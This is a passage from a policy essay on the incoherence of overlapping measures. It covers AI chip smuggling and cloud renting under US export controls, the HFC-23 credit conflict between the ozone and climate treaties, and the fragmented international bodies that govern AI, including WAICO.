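The researchers estimated this total in two ways. For the supply side, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted the sum for doubtful allegations, and assumed that authorities and journalists had spotted roughly a quarter of what went missing. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were separate, because both calculations use some of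 the same press reports. A comparable ChinaTalk estimate from 2025 was 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range.

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warned while smuggling was still limited that it could grow. The Center for a New American Security gave a similar warning in late 2023, according to Epoch AI. But Chinese customs officers do not enforce American law, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the United States has to intercept the chips as they leave the country or find them in a third country.

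Penalties have grown but look small beside the illegal trade. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for illegally moving semiconductor technology to China. More than half came from one case about manufacturing equipment, not AI chips. In a single indictment, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. No court has yet tested that figure, and the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

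### Renting what one may not buy

Chinese companies could also rent chips located abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Neither firm needed to smuggle anything, because US law, as then understood, controlled the chips but not their remote use.

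WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". This made sense for ordinary cloud computing, where customers mostly store files and run websites, but much less sense once customers could rent the machines that the government wanted to keep out of China.

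Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the capacity that cloud companies could commercially offer, so it reflects the size of the market more than Chinese use. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure if press reports are accurate, and ChinaTalk's analysts estimate about one million. Renting, which the law treated as ordinary business, may thus have supplied as much computing power as smuggling, which was a crime.

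The first attempt to deal with this created another gap. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and took limited steps against remote access. Companies were due to comply from 15 May. Days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not say what would replace it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did warn that training AI models for Chinese companies could raise suspicions of military or weapons use, but such a warning is much weaker than a general licence requirement.

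The gap lasted eighteen months, until BIS put an interim rule into force on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any foreign data centre that gives companies from China, other countries under US arms embargoes, or Macau more than 12 million units of computing power on BIS's performance measure. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates that threshold to 758 H100 chips. Tencent's 15,000 B200 chips would provide about 45 times the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

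The rule also covers the duty to check a data centre's customers, which chip sellers and computing providers could previously leave to someone else. Sellers used to look mainly at the data centre that bought the chips, and BIS had told computing providers that their service was not an export. Sellers must now obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the seller must presume a prohibited use until it resolves the doubt. The requirement continues after delivery, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a data centre that later takes on large Chinese customers may need a licence for chips it already has.

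To address smuggling, the rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's ultimate parent company is American and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has a different exception. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

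| Route to computing power | US law in December 2026 | Best estimate of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips up to the H200 | BIS decides on licences case by case | Up to 1 million chips permitted, not necessarily sold (Institute for Progress) |
| Smuggling | Illegal, with new licence duties for six likely transit countries | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Renting abroad | Licence needed above the threshold | Probably most of the 670,000 or so H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent in all countries (King) |
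| Renting inside the United States | The new rule does not apply | No separate estimate |

### Was there ever a gap?

BIS now disputes part of this history. Since October 2023, companies had needed a licence to export advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says this rule always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power remotely. BIS has invited companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Even if BIS is right, there was still a gap, though smaller than people thought, because the old rule would not have covered a large data centre where a Chinese company rented 40% of the computing power.

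There is also some doubt about whether BIS has the power to regulate renting at all. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power explicitly, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed the law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. If a court ruled that BIS lacks this power, part of the gap would reopen even if the text of the rule stayed the same.

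Under a rule of its own, Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could comply and still rent 40,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 53 times the amount at which BIS requires a licence. Nvidia's approval therefore does not prove that a data centre operator is acting legally.

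Congress had noticed the renting gap by 2024, when the House passed an earlier version of the bill that then stalled in the Senate. Tan suggests the gap was worth leaving open because renting kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology, earned money for American firms and gave Washington a threat it could hold in reserve. It might also have let intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing. He infers that the inaction may have had a strategic purpose, but disagreement could also have caused it. BIS (2026) announced the new rule as the work "of the Department of Treasury and the National Security Council", and WilmerHale reads this unusual credit as a sign of a split inside the government.

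Fear of retaliation was also reasonable. In September 2025, BIS closed a definition gap by extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China retaliated against both this rule and US tariffs with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, Tan writes. The definition had been easy to change, but American manufacturers needed the rare earths. BIS then suspended the ownership rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

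The November 2026 rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country has not been exported. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. He also thinks these companies have avoided American data centres until now because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If they start renting there, BIS will not be able to stop them by refusing an export licence, but American intelligence agencies will probably learn more about what they are training.

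## How can one measure undo another?

A measure can apply everywhere it should and still fail because another measure works against it. The office that suspended shredder owners for reporting accidents undermined the work of the inspectors, who needed those reports. Measures can conflict in at least three ways.

Sometimes two measures impose duties that nobody can meet at once. Suppose a biosecurity law requires DNA suppliers to keep customer records for at least five years, and a privacy law requires them to delete the same records within two. If the privacy law allowed seven years instead, the laws would still differ but wouldn't conflict, because a supplier could keep the records for six. Governments that regulate the same AI developer could create similar conflicts, but they would at least hear about them, because a company that can't comply will complain.

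A conflict is harder to notice when one measure rewards what another restricts, because nobody has to break a rule and the people who collect the reward have good reason to keep quiet about it.

A measure can also cancel another's effect by fixing the total in advance. Suppose the shredder country allows only 500 sales a year and has a long waiting list. A safety campaign that persuades 50 farmers not to buy a shredder leaves sales at 500, because the next 50 people on the list get the machines.

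*Smart Regulation* (1998), a book on environmental policy by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky with Darren Sinclair, divides combinations of policy instruments into those that are inherently complementary, those that are inherently counterproductive, and those whose effect depends on the context. Gunningham and Sinclair still prefer complementary mixes to single instruments in a 2017 chapter, also titled *Smart Regulation*. But a single number, such as a price, can make a combination counterproductive, as happened when two environmental treaties applied to the same factories.

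### Two treaties and one factory

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. It damages the ozone layer and warms the climate. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, countries are phasing out its use as a refrigerant but not as a raw material. In 2007, members brought forward the schedule for developing countries. These countries had to freeze production in 2013 instead of 2016 and cut it by 97.5% by 2030. The treaty's Multilateral Fund helps them pay for this.

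Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. It does not harm the ozone layer, but climate negotiators counted each tonne as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most factories in developing countries released it into the air.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave them a reason to stop. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in rich countries could buy the credits instead of making the same cuts themselves. Burning HFC-23 was a cheap way to earn many credits. According to the campaign group CDM Watch (2011), 19 HFC-23 projects had received 288 million credits, about half of all the credits issued by then.

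### What the waste was worth

If w is the weight of HFC-23 that a factory produces per tonne of HCFC-22, the credits for each tonne of HCFC-22 are:

11,700 × w

The table uses a credit price of $10 and a destruction cost of $6 per kilogram of HFC-23, both from the UN climate secretariat's technical paper *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (UNFCCC, 2005). The table excludes the small emissions from burning the gas.

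| By-product ratio (w) | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Value at $10 each | Cost of destruction | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | $3,510 | $180 | $3,330 |
| 1.5% | about 176 | $1,755 | $90 | $1,665 |

HCFC-22 sold for between $1,000 and $2,000 a tonne, so a factory with a ratio of 3% could earn more from its waste than from its product. Letting the ratio rise from 1.5% to 3% was worth an extra $1,665 per tonne of HCFC-22. Without credits, a manager would want less HFC-23, because producing it wastes fluorine the factory has paid for.

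A price of $10 per credit was realistic. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), another campaign group, reported that the World Bank had been involved in buying almost 129 million HFC-23 credits for $980 million, or about $7.60 each. The market price in 2010 was about $17. China took 65% of the revenue in tax, but a factory with a ratio of 3% would still have kept about $1,050 per tonne of HCFC-22 after paying for destruction.

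Schneider, Graichen and Matz foresaw this in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions* (2005). They estimated that the net income from credits would equal 11% to 458% of the refrigerant's price, depending mostly on the price of credits, with a middle estimate of 103%.

### The safeguards

The CDM's Executive Board approved the first rules for HFC-23 projects in July 2003 and suspended them in September 2004 to reconsider the incentives. Its revised rules had three safeguards:

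- Only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could earn credits.
- A factory could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than its highest annual output in those years.
- The ratio used to calculate credits could not exceed the factory's lowest annual ratio in those years, or 3% if that was lower.

UNFCCC expected that the limit to existing output would "largely eliminate" the incentive to expand production beyond its 2004 level. But its paper also recorded warnings from outside experts and the public that credits might encourage factories to keep up production after demand fell. They also warned that, if the income was high enough, factories might make extra HCFC-22 and release it just to have more HFC-23 to burn.

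### What the factories did

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Schneider used data from registered projects to test whether the reductions in HFC-23 emissions were real. He found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits, and that CDM rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) sets out a similar analysis in more detail. ThinktoSustain names Schneider as the person who evaluated the data. The analysis covered 163 monitoring reports from 19 projects, in which factories recorded their output and waste. It compared each factory's output and ratio of waste to output with the limits for credits, then looked for periods when the factory had already reached its annual limit.

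Most factories kept their ratios at or just above the level that earned the maximum number of credits, although many of the ratios had varied much more before the scheme. In two monitoring periods, factories could earn no credits, and both factories ran at much lower ratios. One of them, the Changshu Haike factory in China, averaged 1.1% over five months without credits, compared with a lowest annual ratio of 1.64% before the scheme, while its output of HCFC-22 stayed in the normal range. Another factory cut production or shut down when it reached its output limit in April 2008, then started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

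Two periods are a small sample, and the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* points out that the ratio also depends on how hard a factory is running and on the age of its catalyst. A factory that must close for annual maintenance would also sensibly do so after reaching its limit. But these explanations don't account for so many factories staying just above the most profitable ratio. The panel, which advises the Board, counted twelve factories that stopped production at the output limit, two that stayed below it and six that exceeded it. The six that exceeded it suggest that some of the demand for HCFC-22 had nothing to do with credits.

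The safeguards had become targets, because a factory lost credits if it reduced its ratio below the limit or produced less than its historical maximum. Some factories may also have had time to influence those limits, because the Board approved the scheme in 2003 but based the limits on data up to the end of 2004.

The ban on new factories stopped people from building them to earn credits, but it caused a different problem because the credits went to older factories. Carbon Market Watch's *Digression* notes that these were the ones the Multilateral Fund was likely to close first. One treaty could therefore pay a country to reduce its production of HCFC-22 while the other rewarded the same factories for continuing to produce it.

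Still, the safeguards seem to have had some effect. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* describes three large Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's credit scheme for industrialised countries. It reports that the projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then increased production of the gases to unprecedented levels.

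### Could the Board have refused to pay?

Schneider proposed issuing credits for only part of the destroyed HFC-23. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a published comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) praised the evidence but argued that the Board could not credibly hold back credits.

Calel's argument is a two-step game. Suppose a factory would emit 100 units without an incinerator and 5 with one, and the owner's next-best business would emit 2. The factory is worth running only with credits. The Board would prefer the owner to choose the other business, but once the factory is running, emissions will be 100 units if the Board refuses credits and 5 if it issues them, so it issues them. The owner expects this and runs the factory, so emissions are 5 units instead of 2. Calel thinks repeating the game would not help, because the owner always does best by producing.

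The model explains why a threat to withhold credits might fail, but it counts only the factory's emissions. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* describes the CDM as pure offsetting, in which each tonne saved creates a right to emit a tonne elsewhere. The 95 credits therefore let their buyers emit 95 units, so total emissions are 100 whether or not the Board issues the credits. A Board that also counted the buyers' emissions would have much less reason to give in.

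### Did the credits increase emissions?

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) did not necessarily give factories too many credits for destroying HFC-23. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that factories also destroyed some HFC-23 without receiving credits for it. The limits on credits stayed fixed, so if a factory would have grown without the CDM, the scheme gave it too few credits.

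One study compared the credits for 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 with three projections of what the factories would otherwise have emitted. In the middle projection, the projects received credits for 41,527 tonnes of HFC-23. Credits for about 5,926 tonnes were undeserved, but the factories also destroyed 5,941 tonnes without receiving credits, so the two amounts nearly cancelled out.

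This result depends heavily on the projection. With lower emissions growth, the undeserved credits exceeded the uncredited destruction by 7,977 tonnes, and with higher growth the uncredited destruction was 34,000 tonnes larger. The middle projection relied on one expert's suggestion about how an individual factory might grow. The study gives good reason to doubt that HFC-23 credits clearly increased total emissions, but it can't establish that they had no effect. It also leaves out damage to the ozone layer, so the two treaties could have been in conflict even if the undeserved credits and uncredited destruction were equal.

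### How the EU and the Board responded

In June 2011, the European Commission banned HFC-23 credits from the EU's emissions trading system from the start of 2013, with a short extension for emissions from 2012. It argued that high returns from the credits kept production of HCFC-22 at the maximum the rules allowed, which undermined the ozone treaty's new phase-out schedule. It also noted that the use of these credits was inconsistent with member states' payments into the Multilateral Fund. Those payments went towards phasing out HCFC-22, while European companies were helping to keep it profitable by buying the credits.

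The Board changed its rules in November 2011, the Environmental Investigation Agency reports. The new rules cut the ratio used to calculate credits to 1%, according to Munnings and colleagues. A factory therefore no longer gained by letting its ratio rise above 1%. But at $10 a credit, it could still earn $1,170 for each tonne of HCFC-22 it produced. CDM Watch had asked for a ratio of 0.2%, which would have reduced the amount to $234. Existing projects could also keep the old rules until their crediting periods of seven or ten years ended.

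China and India opposed tighter rules in 2010, according to Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty*. A director of the Environmental Investigation Agency accused them of also blocking controls on HFCs under the ozone treaty to protect their income from credits. That is a campaigner's view of their motives, but both countries clearly had a lot of money at stake.

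Banning the credits ended the conflict between the treaties but risked opening a gap in climate policy. If factories stopped destroying HFC-23 when they lost the income from credits, they could release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to an estimate that Munnings and colleagues cite.

Paying for destruction directly would have avoided both problems. NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* (2010) describes a proposal to control HFC-23 at every factory and pay the actual cost of destruction plus a reasonable return. On the figures in the table, a factory with a ratio of 3% would receive $180 per tonne of HCFC-22 plus a profit margin, instead of $3,510. HFC-23 credits were thus counterproductive in Gunningham and Grabosky's sense because the payment was almost twenty times the cost, not because they were inherently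 so.

### Replacing one problem with another

The ozone treaty had a second conflict with climate policy. Manufacturers needed substitutes for the chemicals it was phasing out, and HFCs were an obvious choice because they don't destroy ozone. But many are powerful greenhouse gases. A company that switched from HCFC-22 to an HFC did what the ozone treaty encouraged but added to emissions that the Kyoto Protocol was meant to reduce.

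The Kyoto Protocol could not easily prevent this. It set emission targets only for industrialised countries, while demand for refrigeration was growing quickly in developing ones. A factory in a country without a target could therefore switch to HFCs without breaking either treaty.

In October 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol addressed this conflict by adopting the Kigali Amendment, which sets schedules for countries to reduce their production and use of HFCs. It also requires them to destroy HFC-23 from chemical factories as far as practicable from 2020. Because destruction is now required and no longer earns credits, factories have nothing to gain from producing more waste.

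The Kigali Amendment brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, which had already proved effective with other refrigerants, even though HFCs do not harm the ozone layer. The same negotiators could now plan the phase-out of one chemical together with the limits on its replacement. The amendment binds only countries that ratify it, and old equipment can leak HFCs for years, but the treaty no longer gives companies a reason to treat HFCs as a permanent solution.

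### When a cap cancels a cut

Suppose several countries share a fixed cap of 100 permits, each allowing one tonne of emissions. Companies in one country use 40 permits, and companies elsewhere use the other 60. The first country then closes a coal plant that needed 10 permits a year.

If an emissions trading scheme issues permits for 100 tonnes, companies in one country might use 40 of them. When that country closes a coal plant, its companies need only 30 and put the other 10 up for sale. The price falls, and companies elsewhere buy them and emit 70 tonnes instead of 60. People near the plant have cleaner air and permits are cheaper, but total emissions are still 100 tonnes, so the closure has done nothing for the climate. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

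Cancelling the 10 permits changes the result. The cap falls to 90, and so do emissions. If the government cancels only 6, emissions fall to 94. As long as companies want every available permit, emissions are:

permits issued − permits cancelled

This formula does not include the closure, so cancelling 10 permits would cut emissions by 10 tonnes even if the coal plant stayed open. If it did, companies would have to find the cuts elsewhere, probably at a higher price, so the closure makes the lower cap easier to meet. To cancel permits, the government has to give up the money from selling them or buy them from companies, which may explain why it would rather announce the closure and leave the cap alone.

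A cap doesn't always cancel other measures. If companies needed only 85 of the 100 permits, closing the coal plant would reduce emissions from 85 to 75, because nobody else would need the plant's permits. If companies can save permits for later years, however, some of those 10 tonnes may be emitted later instead. National measures can also make politicians more willing to agree to a lower cap next time.

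Credits from outside a cap raise the total that companies under it can emit. If companies under the 100-permit cap can also use 10 CDM credits, they can emit 110 tonnes. Global emissions don't rise if the credited projects prevent 10 tonnes elsewhere. But if 3 of the credits are for destroying HFC-23 that a factory made only to earn them, global emissions are 3 tonnes higher than without the credits.

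## Are many overlapping institutions worse than one central body?

The Kigali Amendment ended a conflict by bringing two groups of chemicals under one treaty. This suggests that giving each problem to one international body would be a simple remedy for incoherence. Governments have done the opposite with AI. More than a hundred international institutions now deal with it in some way, and since late 2025 the United States and China have each founded another. But a central body would also have weaknesses, and both arrangements have failed in the past.

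### What a regime complex is

In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, norms and procedures that states expect one another to follow on an issue. In 2004, the political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term *regime complex* for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with no hierarchy among them. They were writing about plant genetic resources, such as the seeds of wild wheat. The UN's food agency had treated these as the common heritage of humanity, the biodiversity treaty gave each country rights over its own, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) required its members to protect new plant varieties as intellectual property. Governments with different aims could each find a body whose rules suited them.

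Conflicts in a regime complex are hard to settle because there is no hierarchy, so nobody has the authority to decide which institution should give way. Inside a country, a court or a parliament can usually make that decision when two agencies conflict.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses a narrower definition of a regime complex, which requires at least three regimes with overlapping members and interactions that may cause problems. Finding that regime complexes cause problems would therefore be unsurprising. The paper treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. The paper compares centralised and fragmented governance on six points: power; cost; speed and resilience; the trade-off between membership and strictness; forum shopping;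 and coordination.

### The case for one body

A central body can be powerful enough to change what other institutions do. The WTO made equal treatment of its members a basic rule of world trade. Environmental negotiators also avoided trade measures that might conflict with WTO rules, which Cihon and colleagues call a chilling effect. The UN's environment programme has no such power. Overlapping environmental treaties don't have to defer to it, which has led to turf wars and contradictory policies, including on HFCs.

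The chilling effect is also an argument against centralisation. Trade restrictions are one of the few ways to press a country that stays out of an environmental treaty, and the Montreal Protocol uses them. A trade body that deters negotiators from using such restrictions is coherent within its own field but weakens measures in another.

It is also unclear how much of this power belonged to the institution. Cihon and colleagues concede that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had the express support of the United States and may only have given American power an institutional form. In December 2019, two months before their paper appeared, the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

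The argument about staffing is more convincing. If it takes an official 12 weeks a year to follow one international body, including preparation and travel, eight bodies take 96 weeks, or about two full-time officials. A large foreign ministry can easily spare them. A country with only one AI official, who works 46 weeks a year, can follow three bodies and most of a fourth, but not the others. Charities and campaign groups have the same difficulty. Each body also has to hire its own machine learning experts, who are scarce, so several secretariats can weaken one another, as the two shredder inspection schemes did.

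### Slow to build and hard to repair

Central institutions take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 parties. The later round cut tariffs more deeply and in far more countries, but AI could change radically in 91 months. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments.

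A central body may be brittle once it exists. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming itself in the 1990s. One institution is cheaper to lobby than ten, but a powerful company or state can afford to lobby all ten and its poorer opponents can't.

They also note that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. This is true, but less reassuring if each part does a different job. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 20% chance of failing. If any one could do the whole job, the chance that it goes undone is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if each does a different part, the chance that at least one part goes undone is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A single body with the same failure rate would have a 20% chance of failing,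 but its failure would leave the whole job undone.

Dividing the work therefore makes total failure rarer and partial failure more common. That trade is worthwhile if the harm is proportional to the size of the gap, but not if a single gap can let through a catastrophe. The five bodies also may not be independent. If they all get their money from the same government, or their information from the same few AI companies, a problem with that shared source could make them all fail together.

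### Many members or strict rules

Agreements tend to have either broad membership or demanding rules. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change contains few legal obligations, partly because negotiators wanted the United States to be able to join without a Senate vote. The United States joined and then left, but the weaker rules applied to the other members too.

Smaller agreements can sometimes get around this problem. Some scholars think the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, led by the United States, helped climate policy because it won commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. But those commitments were voluntary, so they may have had little effect.

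Strict rules for AI would have to bind the states that lead in developing it, which are also likely to be the most reluctant to accept such rules. Cihon and colleagues note that these states have already resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. A central AI body would probably have to either weaken its rules or do without these states.

### Forum shopping

When several bodies deal with one issue, states can choose the one that suits them, which is called *forum shopping*. A state can move an issue to another body, leave a body, create a new one, or work in several and play them off against each other. It may choose a weak body on purpose, to satisfy voters at home without having to do anything.

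Rich countries used forum shopping in their long dispute with poorer ones over intellectual property. They pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later into the WTO, over the protests of developing states, because the UN's trade and development conference was trying to deal with it. The United States has led most successful cases of forum shopping, which suggests that the tactic mostly helps the already powerful.

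Campaigners against landmines also changed forums, though for a different purpose. Frustrated with slow talks in the UN's conventional weapons forum, they backed a separate treaty, which banned the mines in 1997. The ban is progress and is stricter than the forum's rules, but it covers fewer of the countries that matter, because the United States, Russia and China never joined. Activists have threatened to take autonomous weapons out of the same forum.

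AI companies can also choose which forums to engage with. Leading firms sent representatives to an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, but seemed to give the UN's internet forum lower priority. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether forum shopping will help or harm AI governance overall.

### Can several bodies organise themselves?

Institutions can adjust to one another without a central authority. Several international organisations have tried to cut emissions in their own fields, often because the members of the UN climate treaty asked them to. The WTO grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many regional and sectoral ones, but that process took decades and for many years consisted largely of forum shopping and inaction.

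The political economist Elinor Ostrom was more optimistic about *polycentric* systems, which have many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of one another. In 2010 she argued that such systems can start work on climate change at several levels without waiting for a global agreement, try different policies and learn from the results. Her earlier research with colleagues on American police forces found that small departments often patrolled at least as well as large ones, while specialised services such as crime laboratories benefited from scale. This suggests that the best size depends on the task, so one issue may need both small and large bodies.

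Ostrom also warned that polycentric systems can suffer from inconsistent policies, free riding and activity that moves to wherever the rules are weakest. Her argument for such systems is strongest when the centres can see how the others are doing and want roughly the same result, as when two police departments compete but both want to prevent burglaries.

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe *competitive regime creation*, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one. This can force a complacent body to improve, but it can also leave two bodies that each exist partly to frustrate the other and have little reason to copy what works. Cihon and colleagues doubt that a free market of institutions would regulate itself well in AI, because a few great powers have so much influence over which bodies succeed.

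### Where the AI bodies stand

In 2025, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) report in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that the three researchers found no hierarchy among these institutions, which were concentrated in Europe and only weakly divided by function. If so, many of them do similar work.

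Guey and colleagues chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions for closer study, including China's then still proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They scored each one's emphasis on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. A third score gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. For a law such as the EU AI Act, this score reflects the arrangements for implementing it.

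| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
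| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues' main result is that no existing organisation combined universal membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. Only WAICO and the 2023 initiative, a declaration that WAICO was meant to turn into an organisation, combined the two. Western bodies mostly admitted countries with shared values and concentrated on rights and safety. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second centre of AI governance is forming.

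The corner is less empty than this implies. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all, has a positive orientation and gets the top score for development. It falls outside only because the boundary lies somewhere between +1.0 and +1.5. That boundary is reasonable, though the paper doesn't defend it, because the index adds three principles and subtracts two. An institution that fully emphasised all five would score +1, which makes +1 a better midpoint than zero.

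The subtraction is a more serious problem because it treats safety and development as opposites. A programme that gave poorer countries laboratories to test AI models would serve both, but the index would place it in the middle, along with a body that served neither. The index therefore can't show whether two bodies would reinforce each other.

The scores also rest on the authors' judgement, and they report no test of whether other coders would agree. They judged WAICO on statements of intent but several of its rivals on negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which doesn't discredit the study but is another reason to want an independent check.

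They did make three testable predictions, which have held up well so far. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries, to set no political conditions for joining, and to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists the original signatories. Most are developing countries, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership. The agreement stresses participation without conditions tied to political systems or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

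### China's organisation and its American rival

Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and a Chinese spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The article puts the number of founding members at 38. Russia accepted the agreement later in November.

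It is uncertain whether the agreement is in force. The Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, dates both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it to 26 November, so the date may apply only to the decree. WAICO has nevertheless held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times.

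WAICO's relationship with the UN is also ambiguous. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But according to Клерк.ру, the agreement treats the UN as the central platform. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

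Guey and colleagues think the design best suits a body that helps developing countries agree on a position and take it to larger forums, "a caucus with an address". They also think WAICO is well placed to compete with Western clubs. Their draft noted that sceptics, including Arindrajit Basu writing for the Carnegie Endowment, asked who would fund WAICO and who would make its decisions. WAICO may have influence even without good answers to these questions. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that it needs no formal authority to shape how the world uses AI, presumably because members that adopt Chinese technology may also adopt Chinese standards.

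No G7 or EU country was among the original signatories. China has since invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The article adds that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips. China made the same offer to the European Commission, which had already signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU, as the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az reports in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*.

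Pax Silica and WAICO do different jobs, although together they look like a case of competitive regime creation. Pax Silica deals with who can make and buy chips, while WAICO is meant to spread access to AI. They conflict most directly where WAICO's members want computing power that American export controls deny them. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official called for fair access to computing power for all countries and criticised technological restrictions.

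### The UN, the institutes and the two great powers

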